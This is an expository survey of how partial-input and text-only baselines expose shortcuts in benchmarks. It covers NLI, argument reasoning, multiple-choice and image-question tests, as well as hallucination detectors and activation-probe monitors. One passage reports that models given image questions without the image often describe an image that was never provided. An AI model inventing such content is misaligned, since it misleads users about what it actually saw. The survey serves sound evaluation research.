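In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They used synthetic conversations to train probes on the internal states of Llama 3.3 70B, then tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes and messages about mental health. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. The paper compared the probes with language models that read only the text and were either prompted or fine-tuned for the task. The probes beat the models with about 1 billion parameters and roughly matched those with 8 to 12 billion.

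Vocabulary from the training set is unlikely to explain this result. The first synthetic conversations relied too much on a few telltale words, so McKenzie and colleagues used a bag-of-words classifier to find and remove the worst cases. They trained the probes on the remaining conversations, and the probes still worked on very different texts.

The probes still reacted to single words. They classified a question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" with a food delivery as high-stakes until McKenzie and colleagues removed the word "emergency". The two largest rivals, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored higher than the probes just by reading the conversation and answering a question about it. The text was therefore enough for a sufficiently capable model, as the inequality above implies. The probe's practical advantage is that it needs about a million times less computation than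 a separate medium-sized language model, because the monitored model has already computed the internal states.

In *Structured but Silent* (October 2026), Choo, Song and colleagues used deliberately misleading wording to test probes that predict what a user's request requires of an AI agent. The probes answer three questions: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs any calculation or comparison, and whether it changes something, as a booking does. A prediction counts as correct only if all three answers are right. On 920 ordinary requests, probes in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 92.5% and 94.8%, while the best text-only classifier scored 86.0%.

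They then wrote 220 requests that contain a false clue. One says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests that the agent must look up live data, but the answer is in the request. On these requests the probes scored 58.2% to 62.3%, and the best text-only classifier scored 38.6%. When the false clue concerned calculation, the word-count classifier was right about calculation 44.3% of the time, so the wording pushed its accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. The probe in Llama was right 67.1% of the time.

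One text-only baseline was a classifier on sentence embeddings from E5, a neural network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. E5 can take word order into account, yet the classifier scored only 37.3% on the misleading requests. The probes are therefore unlikely to have done better only because the text-only baselines ignored word order. A fine-tuned transformer would have been an even stronger baseline.

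The false clues hurt the probes badly too. The Llama probe lost 34 points between the two tests, and the word-count classifier lost 45. The result shows that the probes use more than the surface cues available to the text-only classifiers. Choo and colleagues did not test whether a model uses the same information when it chooses a tool. When they asked the four models to classify the ordinary requests in words, with four solved examples in the prompt, the models scored between 54% and 69%.

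### Answer length and hallucination detectors

Hallucination detectors try to predict whether a model's answer is false. Some measure how much the model's answers vary across repeated attempts at the same question, and others read its internal states. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) found that simple rules based on answer length can rival such methods.

Length can be a good predictor of errors, because a longer answer usually makes more claims. If each of $k$ claims is false with probability $q$, independently of the others, the probability that the answer contains at least one false claim is

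$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

If each claim in an answer is independently wrong with probability $q = 0.05$, the chance of at least one error is about 10% for two claims and 40% for ten. Double-checking the longest answers first is therefore a sensible rule, even though it uses no information about what the model knows.

Length can also predict the label when the answer is true. Some evaluations count an answer as a hallucination if it shares too few words with a short reference answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", only one of the six words matches, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.29. With a cut-off of 0.3, this correct answer counts as a hallucination, while "Paris" alone gets a perfect score. A detector that flags long answers then scores well by predicting the labelling method's mistakes, but it would be of little use for finding false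 answers.

In a chest X-ray study, a detector that combined four features scored 0.858, while length alone scored 0.843. The detector may still be worth using, but because counting words scores almost as well, its score is weak evidence that the four features measure anything about the model's uncertainty.

One way to control for length is to balance it between the classes. Baez and colleagues discarded long and short conversations until the sycophantic and non-sycophantic ones had the same average length. But length can still reveal the class when the averages are equal. If all the sycophantic conversations had 50 words and the others were split evenly between 20 and 80 words, the averages would match, but length would still identify the class of every conversation.

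Comparing detectors within length bands is stricter. Researchers sort the answers into groups of similar length and calculate the score separately in each. Suppose that there are 100 short answers, 10 of them false, and 100 long ones, 60 of them false. A detector that only distinguishes short from long gets:

| Answers scored | False | True | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 90 | 0.50 |
| Long | 60 | 40 | 0.50 |
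| All together | 70 | 130 | 0.77 |

The 0.77 comes entirely from comparing long false answers with short true ones, because within a band every answer has the same score.

One hallucination detector from 2026 passed this kind of test, keeping its lead in every length band, so differences in length between the bands cannot explain that lead. Length can still matter within a wide band, since a 90-word answer may be more likely to contain an error than a 60-word one. Other cues in the text, such as phrases that express doubt, may also contribute. Testing length and a word-count classifier as predictors within the same bands would show how much of the lead they can explain.

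## Withholding part of the input

The text-only baselines in the previous section read a whole text but had no access to the language model. For a partial-input baseline, researchers remove the part of the input needed to answer the question and provide only the rest. If the baseline still does well, it must have found the answers some other way.

Nobody can tell whether "The man is asleep" follows from another sentence without seeing that other sentence. In a dataset of such pairs, researchers delete the other sentence from every example, keep the labels and train a classifier on what is left. With a large language model, they can leave the sentence out of the prompt instead of training a classifier. They then compare the result with the majority baseline and with the score of a model that has the full input. A partial-input score near the majority baseline is reassuring, but one near the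 full-input score means that the test can barely distinguish a model that reads the missing part from one that ignores it.

### Natural language inference without the premise

The sleeping man example comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model is given a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 such pairs, crowd workers read photo captions and wrote one hypothesis per label for each caption.

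In 2018, two groups trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier based on words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, against 34.3% for the majority baseline. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a successor with more varied premises, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for the majority baseline.

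In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues trained a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. The table shows its accuracy on six of them, with the best published result at the time in the last column.

| Dataset | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only | Best full-input model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 69.0% | 89.3% |
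| MultiNLI (development data for the first two scores) | 35.5% | 55.5% | 80.6% |
| SPR | 65.4% | 86.6% | 80.6% |
| SciTail | 60.0% | 66.6% | 77.3% |
| SICK | 56.9% | 56.9% | 84.6% |
| DPR | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.5% |

Using only the hypotheses, the network closed 63% of the gap between the majority baseline and the best full-input model on SNLI. On four of the ten datasets, including SICK and DPR, it learned only to predict the majority label. Its largest gains over the majority baseline were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people had written the hypotheses.

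Single words in the hypothesis reveal many SNLI labels. Poliak and colleagues found that all 52 hypotheses with the word "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 with "sleeping". Most of the photos show people doing something, so writing that the person is asleep is a quick way to contradict the caption. "Cat" also signals a contradiction, probably because many of the photos show dogs.

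Some of these cues may have come from the instructions to the workers. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of an entailment. Gururangan and colleagues found "animal" and "outdoors" among the five words most typical of entailments. The guidelines' neutral example added a purpose, "to catch a stick", and purposes and causes are typical of neutral hypotheses. Length also helps predict the label. About half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

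A cue can also be a side effect of automatic editing. One of the ten datasets, FN+, replaces words in a sentence with supposed paraphrases, which sometimes produces nonsense such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked samples of 50 sentences by hand. Of those the network correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed, so it had probably learned to recognise bad grammar.

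### The word "not" in arguments

In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a model gets a claim and a reason and must choose between two warrants, unstated assumptions that could link the reason to a conclusion. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong one is that they all do, which would support the opposite claim. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the dataset, presents the failure of some early models as a sign that models could not solve the task by looking at words and phrases.

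In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) fine-tuned BERT on the task 20 times. In the best run, BERT chose the right warrant 77.0% of the time, close to the 79.8% accuracy of untrained people. This surprised Niven and Kao because the task requires knowledge about the world that the examples do not supply. They examined the questions that were easy for BERT and found that certain words in the warrants, above all "not", predicted the answer.

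They measured such cues with two numbers. A cue applies to a question if it occurs in one of the two warrants but not in the other. If it applies to $\alpha$ of $n$ questions, its coverage is

$$\xi = \frac{\alpha}{n},$$

and its productivity $\pi$ is the share of those $\alpha$ questions in which the warrant with the cue is the right one. With two warrants, a productivity of 50% makes a cue useless. A productivity far below 50% would be as useful as one far above it, since a model could choose the other warrant.

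Someone who always picks the warrant with the cue, and flips a coin when the cue doesn't apply, has an expected accuracy of

$$\xi\pi + \frac{1-\xi}{2}.$$

Across the whole dataset, the coverage of "not" is 64% and its productivity is 61%, so this rule would get 57% right. On the test questions alone, productivity is 52%, and the rule would get just under 52% right. BERT therefore can't have reached 77% through "not" alone, and it relied on "not" less than simpler models did. Niven and Kao also found weaker cues in common words such as "is" and "do" and in word pairs such as "will not".

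To measure all the cues together, they trained BERT on incomplete arguments.

| What BERT reads | Best run | Median run |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 77.0% | 71.2% |
| Warrants only | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| Reason and warrants | 75.0% | 57.4% |
| Claim and warrants | 73.2% | 50.3% |

The warrants alone account for most of BERT's lead over chance. Niven and Kao argue that cues explain all of BERT's performance, because the results of the best runs add up to 77%: 71% from the warrants, four more points from the reason and two from the claim. That sum is fragile because it compares the luckiest runs, and the median run did worse when it also received the reason or the claim.

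Their next test, which is much more convincing, added a mirrored copy of every question with the claim negated and the answer swapped. When the claim becomes that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right warrant becomes that other search engines all redirect to it. Both versions have the same two warrants, so if "not" marks the right warrant in one, it marks the wrong warrant in the other. The productivity of every cue in the warrants becomes exactly 50%, while its coverage stays the same. A classifier that reads only the warrants gives the same answer to both versions, so it gets one of them right.

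BERT averaged 50.4% when trained on the original arguments and tested on the mirrored set, and its best run reached 53.3%. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that a partial-input score shows that a cue exists, not that models use it. Here, however, BERT had the full input and fell to chance, which suggests that it had relied on the cue.

Mirroring works only where researchers can reverse the answer by changing the part of the input the baseline doesn't see. Deleting the easy examples is a poor substitute. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if researchers removed all contradictions containing "no" from SNLI, the word would remain mostly in entailment and neutral hypotheses and become a new cue.

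A partial-input baseline at chance doesn't prove that a dataset is free of cues either. Suppose someone hides a code word, A or B, in each premise and each hypothesis, and the label is "yes" if the two words match and "no" if they differ. Each word occurs equally often with both labels, so the code words don't help a classifier that sees only one sentence, but a classifier that sees both can score 100% without understanding either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) built such a dataset with three labels and nine combinations of code words. Similar cues can also arise by accident. When Niven and Kao included negated claims in the training data, BERT again scored above chance on the mirrored set, which they attribute to patterns that span claims and warrants.

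### Multiple choice without the question

Researchers can remove the question from a multiple-choice item and leave only the options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open language models a few solved examples in this format and then tested them on three benchmarks. The models significantly beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Llama 2 had the largest lead, 33 points, on HellaSwag, where people wrote the right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones.

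Newer models do well even without solved examples. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 of them only the answer options from three benchmarks, and all scored well above random guessing. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Reasoning step by step significantly improved accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw the complete questions, but in only 15 when they saw just the options.

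A trained classifier can extract more from partial input than a prompted model can. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B to pick the right answer from the options alone. For benchmarks without a training set, they trained on half of the test questions and tested on the other half. The last column shows what share of the gap between random guessing and a perfect score the classifier closed.

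| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options only | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |

MMLU-Pro was meant to be a harder version of MMLU, with ten options per question instead of four. The classifier's accuracy rose from 39% on MMLU to 41% on MMLU-Pro, even though the extra options should have made blind answering much harder. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the added wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by language models are easier to tell from the right answer.

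GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag from which earlier researchers tried to remove such problems. When prompted models see only the options, they do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. The trained classifier did better on GoldenSwag, scoring 93% against 87% on HellaSwag. A benchmark can therefore pass a test with prompted models and still contain patterns that a model could learn through training. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends looking for these patterns before release. Designers split the test set into several parts, train a model on the incomplete inputs from all parts but one, test it on the remaining part and repeat this for each part. Every question then gets a score from a model that was not trained on it, and designers can use these scores to find the questions to fix.

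The reverse experiment removes the options and keeps the question. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models this way on medical questions, using another language model to judge the free-text answers. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of that drop shows how much the options help, but some probably comes from questions that no longer make sense without them. For example, a question that asks which of several drugs is safest may have no single answer once the list is gone.

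### Cue, memory or inference

A model that sees the answer options Lyon, Marseille, Nice and Paris, but not the question, might still choose Paris. It might exploit a flaw in the test, such as the last option usually being right. It might remember the question from its training data, in which case it gets credit for having seen the test before. Or it might infer that a question with these options probably asks for the capital of France, which relies partly on knowledge that the test was meant to measure.

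In 2024, Balepur and colleagues tested whether models had memorised the questions with their answer letters. They kept the question but replaced the options with four identical copies of the right answer, so that only a model that remembered the letter could do better than guessing. They also tried empty options and no options at all. The models beat the majority baseline only once, and barely, so there was no sign of such memorisation. The test would not detect it in a model that had seen the same options in a different order.

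They tested whether the models could infer the missing question by asking them to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. This worked about as well as choosing from the options directly on two of the three benchmarks. They also read a sample of the questions Llama 2 wrote for ARC. Of the 43 that made sense and led to the right answer, 42% meant the same as the original question. None of those that led to a wrong answer did.

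Models from 2025 guess the question more often. Balepur and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three of them on ARC. When a model tried to infer the question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly. The written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, though it passed three checks, including whether it mentioned obvious hints the researchers planted.

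The same reasoning also revealed simple cues in the answer options. One question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw only the options, chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle as the odd one out and got the question wrong.

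Memory is often hard to tell from inference. The strongest models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study could reconstruct about a quarter of the medical questions from their answer options. They may have seen those questions in training, or inferred them from distinctive options. Accuracy held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, which suggests that memory explains little of the models' high scores.

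Training on partial inputs can help isolate the effect of cues in the wording. Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when prompted with only the options, and 41% after training on the options from other questions. That training adds little knowledge of the subjects and no memory of the test questions, so most of the 18-point gain probably comes from patterns in how the options are written. The evidence is clearer for fastText, which learned only from SNLI's training sentences and had no general knowledge from pretraining, so it could hardly have inferred a missing photo caption.

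A classifier can learn patterns from training that are also true of the world. The hypothesis-only network beat the best full-input model on SPR, a dataset in which some hypotheses state that a participant in an event was sentient. The network accepted this claim for "Experts" and rejected it for "The campaign". Experts are sentient and campaigns are not, so the network was using a real fact, but the question didn't test whether it could connect two sentences. Poliak and colleagues distinguish this kind of bias from bias due to bad grammar.

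*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) tests whether a trained model uses the question at all by pairing each question with the options from another. A model that depends on the question should then pick the option that was correct for its original question only at chance level, while a model that relies on cues in the options should still find it.

### Images that the model never saw

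Most questions about images should be impossible to answer without the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and reported that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Their answers rarely mentioned that an image was missing and often described one that had not been provided.

That percentage is hard to interpret because it includes the points a model would get by guessing. On yes/no questions, a model that scores 75% with images and guesses at random without them, scoring about 50%, keeps two-thirds of its accuracy. The table therefore also gives the share of each model's lead over chance that remains without images. It covers two of the models on two benchmarks with five options per question, where chance is 20%.

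| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Accuracy kept | Lead over chance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

In the table, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without the images and gained 36.7 points with them. This contradicts Asadi and colleagues' statement that every model's score without images was higher than its gain from having them. The text still helps a lot, but how much depends on the model.

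GPT-5.1 scored lower in most categories when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when it was asked the question as if the image were there. Results from prompts that disclose the missing image can therefore underestimate how much a model can get from the text.

In one experiment, Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on more than 570,000 questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it outscored the leading image models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison favours the language model because the radiologists and image models had no such training on the benchmark's questions, so it doesn't show who reads X-rays better. It does show that a model can get a top score on these questions from their wording alone.

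One remedy is to delete the questions that models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models answered correctly this way, which left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. Lucky guesses explain part of this reduction. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one is right on $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%, of the questions. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with images, which is below chance. Asadi and colleagues caution against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures and use them only to compare the three models.

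Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, filtered questions with a rule less affected by lucky guesses. Five models answered each of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks eight times without the image. The rule removed a question if their average accuracy on it was above 50%, or above 80% for yes/no questions. Even if each model had guessed at random once and repeated that guess all eight times, the rule would have removed only about 10% of four-option questions. It removed 40.7% of all questions. Average accuracy without the image was 66.7% on AI2D, which asks about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which asks college-level questions. The wording of some questions gave away the answer, and others could be answered from general knowledge.

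Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, show why a model may learn to ignore images. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. The lowest possible training loss without the image exceeds the lowest possible loss with it by

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the answer and $I$ is the information that the image adds. Suppose that a dataset asks what colour a banana is, and that 95% of its bananas are yellow and 5% green. A model that ignores the photos and gives those probabilities has an average loss of only 0.20. If the two colours were equally common, ignoring the photos would cost 0.69, so training would push the model much harder to look.

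Ahmed and colleagues found that providing the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, depending on which of ten kinds of image was tested. An average over a mixed benchmark can hide both extremes. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found similar variation within spatial tasks. Some scores barely changed without images, because the models gave a constant answer that was often correct, while others fell by up to 60 points. On one multiple-choice test with a fixed layout, Gemma 4 31B scored 100% without any images.

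Some benchmarks do require the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models answered 40–69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and 5–9% without it.

Tests of whether a model abstains when it cannot answer need the same check. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) trained a classifier to recognise unanswerable image questions from the question text alone. Its AUROC was 100% on one existing dataset, because the dataset's designers had made questions unanswerable by removing options or using standard phrases. On the paper's new dataset, it was 48%, about chance. Researchers can also remove the question instead of the image, and *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, includes both tests.

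### Agents without their documents

An agent that answers questions about a company's records should fail when it cannot open them. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) tested this with 96 questions about the messages, tickets and other files of a simulated company. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered each question twice, once with tools for searching the files and once from the question alone. "Perspective" questions ask whether an employee could have known something at a given time, "counterfactual" questions ask whether an event would have happened without an earlier one, and "silence" questions ask whether an expected event took place.

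| Type | Questions | Answer score without files | Answer score with files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 30 | 0.200 | 0.214 |
| Counterfactual | 27 | 0.220 | 0.063 |
| Silence | 39 | 0.487 | 0.359 |

The agent did better without the files on two of the three types. With so few questions and a single model, luck could account for much of the difference. But access to the files clearly did not help much.

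Flynt suggests that a small gap between the two scores may mean that the wording of the questions gives the answers away. That would be a good explanation if both scores were high, but on the perspective questions both are about 0.2. The correct answer to half of those questions is "yes", so always answering "yes" would score about 0.5 if the score depended only on that answer. An agent that searches badly would also produce a small gap, and one of Flynt's examples supports this reading. The agent opened four meeting transcripts that the employee was not allowed to see and concluded that the employee could have known their contents.

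The counterfactual questions may favour an agent without files. Flynt generated them from causal links in the company's event log, so "yes, the outcome would have changed" is probably right most of the time, and an agent can guess that without reading anything. In another of Flynt's examples, the agent with files opened the right ticket, ignored the message thread listed in it and decided that there was no link. Scoring a constant "yes" predictor on these 27 questions would show how much of the 0.220 comes from the label distribution.

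## What a matched baseline says about understanding

The classifiers that saw only hypotheses got about two-thirds of SNLI right, so reaching that score does not require comparing the two sentences. This counterexample refutes the claim that no system could score so high without understanding the text. The argument does not depend on a theory of understanding, as long as we agree that the baseline does not understand the text.

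The inference also covers only one test and one metric, and only scores up to the baseline's own. It fails if the baseline is more capable than it looks, as when a language model is given only the answer options and infers the missing question. Because the inference is about the test, it doesn't establish whether a particular model got its score in the same way as the baseline. Two predictors can have equal scores and still disagree on many items.

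### Two predictors that both score 80%

Suppose that a test has 100 short reviews, and that a keyword rule calls a review negative if it contains "bad" or "awful". The rule gets 80 right. Its 20 errors include "not bad at all" and complaints that use neither word. A language model also gets 80 right, which can happen in very different ways:

| | Same errors | Unrelated errors | No shared errors |
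|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80 | 64 | 60 |
| Only the model right | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Only the rule right | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Model's accuracy where the rule fails | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Kappa | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |

If the model and the rule make the same errors, both get "not bad at all" wrong, and the rule could replace the model on this test. If their errors are unrelated, the model correctly classifies 16 of the 20 reviews that the rule gets wrong, so the two keywords cannot explain its score.

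The last row applies Cohen's kappa to whether each answer is right or wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, call this measure error consistency and use it to compare image classifiers with people. Two predictors with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and unrelated errors should both be right or both be wrong on a share

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

of the items, which is 0.68 here. Kappa corrects the observed share for this expected one, with the same formula as for labels.

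Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when two predictors are equally accurate, kappa is the share of items on which one would have to copy the other's result if it answered the rest independently. When the accuracies differ, its maximum is below 1. For a rule that is right 60% of the time and a model that is right 95% of the time, kappa cannot exceed 0.15, even if the model fails only where the rule does. Kappa is also noisy. With 100 items and unrelated errors, it typically falls between −0.2 and 0.2, and Klein and colleagues found that confidence intervals are still about 0.2 wide at 400 items.

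Even identical errors would not prove that the model uses the keywords. Geirhos and colleagues treat shared errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, and point out that two sorting algorithms can return the same list by different steps. Wrong labels in the test set can also cause shared errors. If 20 reviews are mislabeled, every predictor that gives the true answers is marked wrong on all 20. Different errors don't prove that the model uses the meaning of the text either, since it may rely on other words.

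In practice, two models can score the same and still get different cases wrong. *Auditing Failure Attribution* examines benchmarks in which a judge model reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and names the step that went wrong. On one of them, GPT-4.1 and a TF-IDF classifier that sees a single step at a time were each right on 82 of 163 failures. Both were right on only 36 of the same failures, fewer than the 41 expected if their results were independent. The classifier did better on errors that researchers had planted (66% against 48%), while GPT-4.1 did better on errors that agents had made on their own (55% against 20%). The tie depends on the mix of errors in the benchmark, two-thirds of which were planted.

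### A cue that exists and a cue that a model uses

Many researchers have dismissed models trained on datasets full of cues because a partial-input baseline did well on the same data. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, object with a thought experiment. Someone who learns a task from examples with the context removed has to rely on the cues, but may learn to do the task properly if given the whole examples, despite the cues.

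They tested this by editing the premise so that the right answer changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. In one SNLI item, a girl walks an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert. In the edited version she rides the ox through the Sahara, which entails the same hypothesis. As with Niven and Kao's mirrored arguments, a classifier that uses only the unchanged part must get one version wrong.

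Srikanth and Rudinger edited 300 SNLI items in this way. They chose from items that either a hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words classifier had labelled correctly. RoBERTa, a transformer fine-tuned on the ordinary SNLI data, got 73% of the edited items right on average, while the bag-of-words classifier, which read both sentences, got 16%. On another 300 items from a related two-label task, RoBERTa scored about 75% and the bag-of-words classifier 24%.

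RoBERTa clearly used the premise, but the paper's title overstates the result. The text reports accuracy "consistently" above 70%, but RoBERTa was right only 42% of the time when an edit turned a neutral item into an entailment.

A simple model gives a rough idea of how strongly the cues pull. Suppose that a classifier follows the cue on a share $c$ of items and reads both sentences on the rest, with accuracy $a$. Its accuracy is

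$$c + (1-c)a \quad\text{where the cue is right, and}\quad (1-c)a \quad\text{where it is wrong.}$$

The difference is $c$. RoBERTa scored 91% on the original SNLI test and 73% on the edited items, so $c$ would be about 18%. This estimate is rough because the original test also contains items without a helpful cue, and the edited premises may be harder for other reasons.

Models perform very differently on items where the cue points to the wrong answer. BERT fell to chance on the mirrored arguments, while activation probes lost about a third of their accuracy on misleading requests but were still much more accurate than word counts.

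Editing premises by hand is slow, so Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, replaced each premise with a random one from the same dataset, which almost always makes the right answer "neutral". They counted how often a model changed its earlier answer of entailment or contradiction. Fine-tuned transformers did so 97% to 100% of the time on RTE, a small inference dataset, but only 47% to 82% of the time on MultiNLI (MNLI). On three question-answering datasets, partial-input baselines beat the majority baseline by 32 to 71 points, but the full models nearly always changed their answers when part of the input was swapped. A strong partial-input baseline therefore does not reliably predict how the full model behaves.

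An experiment by Elazar and colleagues also shows how little accuracy reveals about a model's understanding. They added mismatched sentence pairs labelled "neutral" to the MNLI training data of the transformer T5-large. The share of answers that changed when they swapped the premise rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while accuracy on the ordinary test stayed at 89.3%. But the retrained model may not understand more, because, as they note, a model can pass the swap test just by checking whether the two sentences share words. A random premise rarely shares many with the hypothesis.

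In some cases a model does depend on the cue. In one set of logs in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, planting an error made the agent's written reasoning stop at the faulty step, so a rule that picks the last step with any reasoning finds the faulty step in 310 of 311 runs. Small Qwen models fine-tuned on the labels for these logs scored 99.7% to 100%, against 59% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. When the researchers filled the empty later steps with plausible reasoning, the fine-tuned models lost between 31 and 99 points, while GPT-4.1 lost 4 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. Only the fine-tuned models depended on the cue, although it was available to all of them.

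The fine-tuned models moved their answer to the new last step in at most 8.4% of cases, and otherwise mostly picked some other step after the error. A researcher who checked only whether the answers followed the cue would have wrongly concluded that the models didn't rely on it, so such a test should also report the loss of accuracy.

### When the model beats the baseline, or nobody ran one

A model that beats a baseline has used something the baseline missed, but that may be another cue. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber built the code-word dataset described earlier, in which no partial-input baseline can detect the cue. In the same paper, *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, they also looked for such a cue in SNLI, a real dataset. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 88.3% from both sentences. When they gave it the hypothesis and only the last noun of the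 premise, it scored 74.6%, which closed about a quarter of the gap. In one example, the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying and the noun was "camera". The model correctly chose contradiction, apparently because children facing a camera in the training captions tend to smile.

Feng and colleagues regard the extra noun as useless to people. That is debatable here, since a person might also guess that a boy posing for a photo isn't crying. Still, the task doesn't ask for that guess, and a hypothesis-only baseline could never have found the pattern. Each failed baseline rules out one shortcut, as used by one kind of classifier. Researchers can't list every other shortcut, so beating ten baselines is better evidence than beating one, but the model may still rely on a cue that none of them tests.

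Without a baseline, readers can't draw even these partial conclusions. Suppose a paper reports only that a model scored 80% on the 100 reviews. That score could mean that 80 of the reviews are positive and the model calls everything positive. It could also be a score that the two keywords are enough to reach. Or the best simple rule may get only 55%, and the model has learned something that the rule misses.

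### What is left without nouns

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) compares eight large language models and several fine-tuned transformers on two inference datasets, MNLI and ANLI, after deleting words from the sentences. MNLI's hypotheses contain many cues, and ANLI's should contain fewer because its creators asked people to write hypotheses that fooled strong models. The table shows each model's accuracy on the intact sentences and the share of its lead over chance that remained with all nouns deleted.

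| Model | MNLI, intact | Lead kept without nouns | ANLI, intact | Lead kept without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned (larger version on ANLI) | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7, reasoning before it answers | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

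Models can solve much of MNLI after the nouns are removed, even though a human reader would often be lost. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis describe all scores on ANLI without nouns as close to chance, which is 33%. That is accurate for RoBERTa on the dataset's two harder rounds, where it got about 34%, but slightly overstated for Qwen, which still got roughly 45%.

A drop in accuracy on damaged text is hard to interpret, because it may come from the strange input as well as the missing information. When nouns were removed from the MNLI items, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them, so it was almost a constant predictor. It kept only 22% of its lead over chance in raw accuracy, but 49% after the researchers corrected for its general preference for one answer.

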